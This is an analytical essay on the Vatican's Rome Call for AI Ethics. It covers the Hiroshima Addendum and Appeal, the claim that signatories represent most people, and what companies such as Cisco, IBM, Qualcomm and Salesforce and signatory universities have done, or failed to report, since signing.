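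So it is hard to see how a company that signed in 2020 took on a new duty to label every machine-made image, even under a voluntary agreement. The Addendum is better understood as the organisers' interpretation of what the six principles require of generative AI. That interpretation carries some moral weight, especially with companies whose executives renewed their support in Hiroshima. An organisation that joined later could hardly object that the text was new to it. The organisers could settle whether the Addendum binds signatories by asking each one to accept it in writing.

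### The Hiroshima Appeal

The Appeal has a different subject and went through a different procedure. The programme, WCRP日本委員会's *平和のためのAI倫理* (2024), set aside ten minutes on the second morning for participants to adopt it, more than an hour before the signing of the Call. According to the Japanese organisers, they adopted it unanimously. Some reporting confuses the two texts. Religion News Service wrote that Benanti presented the Appeal, but he presented the Addendum, as Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024) reported.

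Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal* begins with the bombing of 1945, which it treats as the military use of a then leading-edge technology. It then claims that air and marine drones with AI-enhanced autonomy are reportedly carrying out attacks on various battlefields, and that there is a "real danger" of leaving the use of nuclear weapons to AI, without human involvement. The appeal cites no evidence for either claim and does not name a weapon or a battlefield.

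The two language versions also differ on drones. The English version says the weapons "enable attacks to occur without the intervention of human judgment". The Japanese version, WCRP日本委員会's *平和のための AI倫理 広島アピール* (2024), says more cautiously that their use could turn into such attacks. The Japanese wording is easier to defend, because a drone that can steer itself to a target may still need a person's permission to fire.

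The religious basis is the Golden Rule in its negative form: do not do to others what you do not want done to yourself. The drafters describe it as a teaching shared by many religions, including those with long traditions in Asia. It was a practical choice for a gathering that wanted to avoid theology. The rule supports part of the argument quite well, since hardly anyone would want a machine to decide whether they die with no person involved. It is less helpful on the use of force in general, because someone under attack may want others to defend them, with AI if necessary.

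The participants call for peaceful means of resolving differences so that all armed conflicts stop immediately, for the total abolition of weapons of mass destruction, and for a worldwide commitment to use AI only for good and never to harm or destroy life. Taken literally, the third demand would rule out a missile-defence system that uses AI to shoot down a crewed bomber. The Appeal asks states and the UN to take the "steps necessary" as quickly as possible, but it does not ask for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

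Pope Francis (2024), in *Message of the Holy Father Francis*, was more precise. He repeated a distinction from his speech to the G7 leaders a month earlier. A machine makes a technical choice among options, using set criteria or statistical inference, whereas a human can decide, which takes practical wisdom. For example, a drone's software might choose which of ten vehicles best fits the description of a target, but whether to kill the driver is a decision for a human. Francis therefore wanted governments to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban their use, starting with more human control. Diplomats could work with this goal and first step more easily than with the Appeal's general promise.

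The Appeal probably does not commit any company. The published text carries no signatures and names no company, and the Vatican's release attributes it to the four organising partners. In the opening lines, the religious leaders speak "along with" representatives of business, the UN and other fields, and the participants adopted the text without dissent. But a firm that sells AI to armed forces could not easily accept a ban on using AI to harm life, and an executive's attendance is too little evidence that Microsoft, IBM or Cisco accepted one.

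The Vatican returned to the subject in July 2026, when it hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates that ended with a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the assembly was explicitly presented as a result of Leo XIV's encyclical, which suggests that the Hiroshima Appeal was not its main starting point.

### Does the Call represent most people on Earth?

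In their closing release, the organisers cited a Pew Research Center figure that 85% of the world's population identifies with a religion. They added that leaders representing all major religions had signed, and concluded that this makes the Call "representative of most people on the planet". Ichikawa repeated the argument without questioning it.

Pew's 2025 report on religious change between 2010 and 2020 puts the share lower, at about 76%, partly because Pew revised how it measures religion in China. The organisers could not have known this in July 2024, and 76% is still a large majority.

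The inference is much weaker than the figure because it holds only if each signatory can speak for everyone who shares their religion, and few can. The Bahá'í International Community comes closest, because Bahá'ís have a single world governing body, but their religion is small. The World Fellowship of Buddhists is a federation with no power over what individual Buddhists believe. Guru Nanak Nishkam Sewak Jatha, based in Birmingham, England, is one Sikh organisation among many. The Catholic Church has a central authority, but Catholics make up less than a fifth of the world's population.

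A religious leader's position does not show what followers think, even when the leader has clear authority. Catholic teaching forbids artificial contraception, for example, but many Catholics use it. The gap could be wider on AI, since most believers have probably never heard of the Rome Call. The organisers would need surveys to show that believers support the six principles.

A more modest and defensible claim is that the Call has signatories from an unusually wide range of religions, and that some of them run schools, charities and places of worship where they could teach its principles.

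## What have companies and universities done with their signatures?

Religious leaders can teach the Rome Call's principles, technology companies can build them into products, and universities can train the people who do that work. Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce signed between April 2024 and October 2025, and universities have been joining since 2020. Most of the policies and courses these signatories cite were under way before they signed. As far as the public record shows, none has published the kind of report that the joining conditions require.

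### Cisco

Chuck Robbins, chief executive of the networking company Cisco, signed the Call in Rome on 24 April 2024, after an audience with Pope Francis. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024), Robbins said that Cisco was building the infrastructure and security systems behind AI, and that the Call's principles matched the company's belief in trust. Archbishop Paglia welcomed Cisco's expertise in infrastructure and security. Paolo Benanti argued that AI depends on computing power and connections as well as data. That is a sensible reason to recruit Cisco, although a company that carries data between AI systems has less control over a model's biases than the company that trains it.

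Neither side announced a new rule for Cisco's products. Paglia spoke of combining an "already present corporate commitment" with the Call's principles. Cisco's article about joining lists six principles that guide its AI development: transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy, security and reliability. Cisco accurately describes them as largely aligned with the Call's six. Fairness roughly covers what the Call means by impartiality, and Cisco lists privacy and security separately where the Call combines them.

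Inclusion is the only Rome Call principle without a separate counterpart on Cisco's own list, so the signature could have added most there. Ten months later, at a university's signing ceremony in Portugal, Cisco's Miguel Moreira said that technology has to be available to everyone "at the same level". This was an aim, and Cisco has not tied a policy on access to its signature.

### IBM, Qualcomm and Salesforce

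IBM signed in 2020 and renewed its commitment in January 2023 and again at Hiroshima in July 2024. There, IBM (2024) offered more evidence than any other company has. It cited its Principles for Trust and Transparency, an internal AI Ethics Board that oversees risk assessment, its Granite language models, and the AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations that promotes open-source AI.

IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency date from 2018, two years before the Call. On a video page featuring Francesca Rossi, its global leader for AI ethics, IBM says they already contain the Call's six principles. IBM co-founded the AI Alliance after the Call, in December 2023, but describes the Alliance's goal only as "in line with" the Call, not as a result of it. IBM also reported that Stanford had recognised Granite as one of the most transparent major models. This is the closest thing to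 an outside check on any of the companies, but it covers only transparency, one of the six principles, and IBM did not present it as a test of compliance with the Call.

Qualcomm, which designs chips for phones and other devices, joined on 13 June 2025. Its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said the Call "complements our Responsible AI Principles", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, followed on 27 October 2025. Its president and chief legal officer, Sabastian Niles, signed for the company and cited Agentforce, its line of AI agents, as an example of trusted innovation. Fortune (2021) had mentioned Salesforce's ethical AI team almost four years earlier.

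In the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), Monsignor Pegoraro called the signing crucial because it was about "translating ethics into practice", but neither he nor Niles named a practice that would change.

The joining conditions favour companies that already have principles and ethics teams, so these older policies are not in themselves a sign of bad faith, though they make any effect of signing harder to detect. The conditions also require new commitments to apply the Call, but the companies' announcements include none.

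### The developers that have not signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, do not appear to have signed. When Salesforce joined, the organisers named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the earlier technology signatories. The Rome Call newsroom announced no further technology company between then and mid-November 2026.

Google is not on the organisers' later lists of signatories, although Queens Jewish Link reported that Google executives were among those who signed at Hiroshima in 2024. The report is probably wrong, since the organisers would hardly have left Google out if it had joined. The mistake may have arisen because Yeshiva University's delegation included a former Google vice-president.

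These developers are willing to sign voluntary pledges. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, a separate pledge from French President Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms. That promise is more specific than anything in the Rome Call's six principles, but the French safety group CeSIA still complained that the pledge was too weak.

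The Vatican also has contacts with AI developers that do not involve signing the Call. For example, it invited Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to the May 2026 release of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*.

### The Notre Dame summit

Universities started to join in the Call's first year. The board of Sapienza University of Rome voted unanimously in June 2020 to have its rector sign, and the university joined that October. The board's resolution, *Adesione alla “ROME CALL FOR AI ETHICS”* (2020), approves the signature but does not assign anyone to apply the principles.

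The largest university signing came on 27 October 2022, at a two-day summit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. The Pontifical Academy for Life, IBM and Notre Dame organised it, which makes recruitment IBM's clearest contribution to the Call. Representatives of 36 universities attended, and eight of the universities signed:

- University of Notre Dame and University of Florida, United States
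- University of Navarra and Schiller International University, Spain
- Catholic University of Croatia
- SWPS University, Poland
- Chuo University, Japan
- University of Johannesburg, South Africa

The other 28 did not sign at the summit. IBM's later figure of 40 institutions is slightly higher than the host's count.

Much of the discussion was about teaching. According to the National Catholic Reporter, Casey Fiesler, who teaches information science at the University of Colorado, argued that universities should stop treating ethics as a specialism separate from the rest of computing. Joseph Glover, Florida's provost, said AI software can indicate that a student is under stress or likely to drop a class, and asked what a university is obliged to tell students when it may know things about them that they do not know themselves.

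Glover's question is a good test of the Call because two of its principles support different answers. Transparency suggests telling the student about the prediction and how the software reached it, while privacy suggests that the university should perhaps not have gathered the data at all.

The proposals in the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* were about teaching and research, however, and did not deal with universities' own use of such software. Four years later, there is little public sign of progress on them:

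| Proposal in 2022 | Visible result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A shared catalogue of courses and modules | No public catalogue |
| Joint pressure on accrediting bodies to put AI ethics in required curricula | No public campaign |
| Pooled resources among the universities | Grants from the Notre Dame–IBM lab to projects at two other signatories |
| More incentives for academics to study AI ethics, from universities and funding agencies | Grants from the same lab, but no known joint scheme |

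### What followed at Florida and Notre Dame

The University of Florida has the clearest teaching record of the eight. It says it requires an ethics course in all its certificates and majors related to AI and data science. Inside Higher Ed's *Building an AI University* mentions the ethics requirement for certificates alongside the Rome Call, which is about the closest public link between any course and the Call.

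But Florida had begun this work before it signed, though the signature may have strengthened its commitment. The podcast host Derek Bruff learned from the university that its staff began planning the wider programme, AI Across the Curriculum, in 2021. In February 2022, eight months before the summit, Florida joined 14 other universities in a National Humanities Center project to write courses on responsible AI. The University of Florida's *UF selected to help develop national AI curriculum with focus on ethics* (2022) shows that Google supported the project, so a company outside the Call helped to pay for ethics teaching at Florida before the university joined.

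Notre Dame's work has mainly been research. IBM has promised its joint lab with the university $20 million over ten years. In 2024 the lab awarded $942,117 to 17 projects on the ethics of large AI models. Teams at two other universities that signed at the summit led projects. The team at the Catholic University of Croatia studied how language models affect collective memory, and the one at Johannesburg studied large models and culture in Africa.

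These grants are the best evidence of cooperation between signatories, but they are not strong evidence that the Call caused it. The lab existed before the summit and funded researchers in many countries. In the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2024 CFP Projects* (2025), the organisers of a forum on the research describe all 17 projects without mentioning the Call. The lab then cut the next round to six projects and $345,000, citing a change of strategy. None of the six had a lead investigator from the other seven universities that signed in 2022.

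One of the 2025 grants went to a team that included William Hasselberger of Universidade Católica Portuguesa. The lab announced the grant in January and the university signed the Call in February, so their cooperation can't be counted as a result of the signature.

Notre Dame has developed a different framework for its own teaching on AI. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan created DELTA, a faith-based approach to AI ethics, and launched it at the university in September 2025. The university's *What is DELTA?* presents the framework as a response to Pope Leo's encyclical.

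### A network or a list?

When universities signed the Call in 2022, the University of Notre Dame announced that they would collaborate regularly, and the University of Florida expected them to share tools and teaching materials and to meet. A week after the summit, the Universidad CEU San Pablo in Madrid announced that it had joined too. Its *The University promotes an ethical approach to AI* (2022) describes the Call itself as an international network of higher education institutions. There is no public record of regular meetings since then.

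The list did grow. Comillas, another university in Madrid, signed at a bioethics seminar in March 2023. Ari Berman, the president of Yeshiva University in New York, signed in Hiroshima in 2024, and the rector of the University of Azuay in Ecuador signed on a visit to Rome. Between October 2025 and January 2026 the organisers added a school, the Ursuline Academy of Dallas, and two institutes, the Arrupe Virtual Learning Institute and the Roya Institute for Global Justice. The Roya Institute presented joining as part of its existing work on human rights.

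Some of these signings created contacts. Cisco, IBM and Microsoft all sent speakers to the Portuguese ceremony in February 2025. Isabel Capeloa Gil, president of Universidade Católica Portuguesa, argued there for supervising AI without "hyper-regulating" it, according to the university's *ROME CALL*. She compared hyper-regulation to stopping the sea with one's hands. Her view is somewhat at odds with the 2020 text, which asks for new regulation of higher-risk technologies.

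Signatories also work together in groups unrelated to their membership. After an October 2025 summit on AI ethics in Rome, Deseret News (2025) reported a plan for computer scientists at Notre Dame, Yeshiva, Brigham Young and Baylor to design a tool that evaluates AI programs. The tool could help users more than another signature would, if the universities build it.

The Academy's main academic project of 2026 was also open to outsiders. With the Rome office of the UN's University for Peace and the Pontifical Lateran University, the Academy invited papers for AI4Peace, a symposium in Rome on 20–22 September about preventing conflict and protecting human rights. The organisers planned to publish through an academic journal. The RenAIssance Foundation's invitation, *AI4Peace 2026* (2026), is open to work from many disciplines and does not require authors to belong to a signatory or apply the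 Call's principles. The Foundation's three-year agreement with the University for Peace took effect in February 2026.

This evidence suggests that the Call's university network is mostly a list of signatories, with some useful contacts and occasional events. A shared course catalogue would be an easy way to make it more than a list, since several members already teach AI ethics.

### What the signatories have reported

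The organisers require signatories to report their initiatives, and the first anniversary in February 2021 was an obvious time to start. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *Building momentum on the ethical approach towards Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Darío Gil listed IBM's governance framework, risk assessments, staff training and open-source toolkits. Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke of a respectful and inclusive conversation about technology. Qu Dongyu said that FAO used ethical AI in its work, but did not name a system. None of the three gave results that outsiders could check.

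Later announcements follow much the same pattern. IBM gives the most detail, but it lists its policies without reporting how well they work. No university seems to have published an account of what it did under the Call either.

A useful report would compare practice before and after signing. For example, a company with 100 AI products might have tested 40 of them for bias in the year before it signed and 70 in the year after. A new law or a worried customer might explain the increase. If the company also reported that it had added 20 of those tests to meet a commitment under the Call, readers could at least see what it credited to its signature and ask about the 30 products still untested.

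Among the universities, the Mediterranea University of Reggio Calabria in southern Italy comes closest to claiming such an effect, though only as a plausible forecast. In *L’Università Mediterranea aderisce alla Call for AI Ethics* (2025), it announced a research dialogue with Benanti and expected this to create opportunities for young researchers, partly thanks to its membership.

No independent evaluation of the signatories' conduct appears to be public, and there is no public sign that the organisers have reprimanded or removed any of them. Perhaps none has deserved it, but it is impossible to know without reports or an outside check.

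### Are the pledges for show?

When the Call was launched, Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, was already asking for more. She argued that technology companies need binding, detailed policies and that "specificity is critical", according to Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020). Her institute wanted companies to let outside researchers analyse their technology and to protect whistleblowers. A signatory could adopt either measure as its concrete commitment to the Call, and journalists could check whether it had.

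The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) raised the charge of "ethics washing", the use of ethical promises to deflect criticism and ward off regulation. The Call's request for new rules partly answers this charge, but the article pointed out that the signatories proposed no specific way to make them and no restrictions on facial recognition.

Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had a different complaint. TechTarget reported that he called the principles "an impossible dream" because technology has limits and cultures define ideas such as privacy and bias differently. Definitions do differ, but that is also a reason for each signatory to publish its own. If a company explained which test of bias it uses, critics would have something specific to dispute.

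In 2020 the Academy replied that the Call was a "first step toward awareness and engagement". That was reasonable at the time, but it is less persuasive after six years. Pegoraro has more recently defended the Call in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Archbishop Pegoraro*, arguing that events have strongly confirmed it because AI cannot decide by itself what deserves protection. Many critics would agree with him about that, but they doubt whether the companies act on it.

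In 2021, IBM's Rossi told Fortune that companies that take AI ethics seriously will have a competitive advantage as concern about it grows. If she is right, companies have a commercial reason to behave well whether or not they sign. The same concern also gives them a reason to want a good reputation. In Cisco's research, 60% of consumers said they had lost trust in organisations because of how those organisations used AI. A ceremony at the Vatican could help companies win back some of that trust without changing their products. Rossi also argued that technology is neither ethical nor unethical and that what matters is "the whole ecosystem around it". This is a better argument for a pledge that brings companies and universities together.

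Benanti has been the most candid about the Call's limits. He told Cisco's writers that it is "not about evaluation or compliance" but a voluntary "offer of value", and that the best outcome would be for it to become unnecessary. That description is hard to reconcile with the conditions for joining, which require concrete commitments and reports. He compared the Call to New York's Central Park, which takes land away from developers but makes the area around it more valuable. But the city used its legal powers to acquire that land, so the park is a better example of regulation than of a voluntary pledge.
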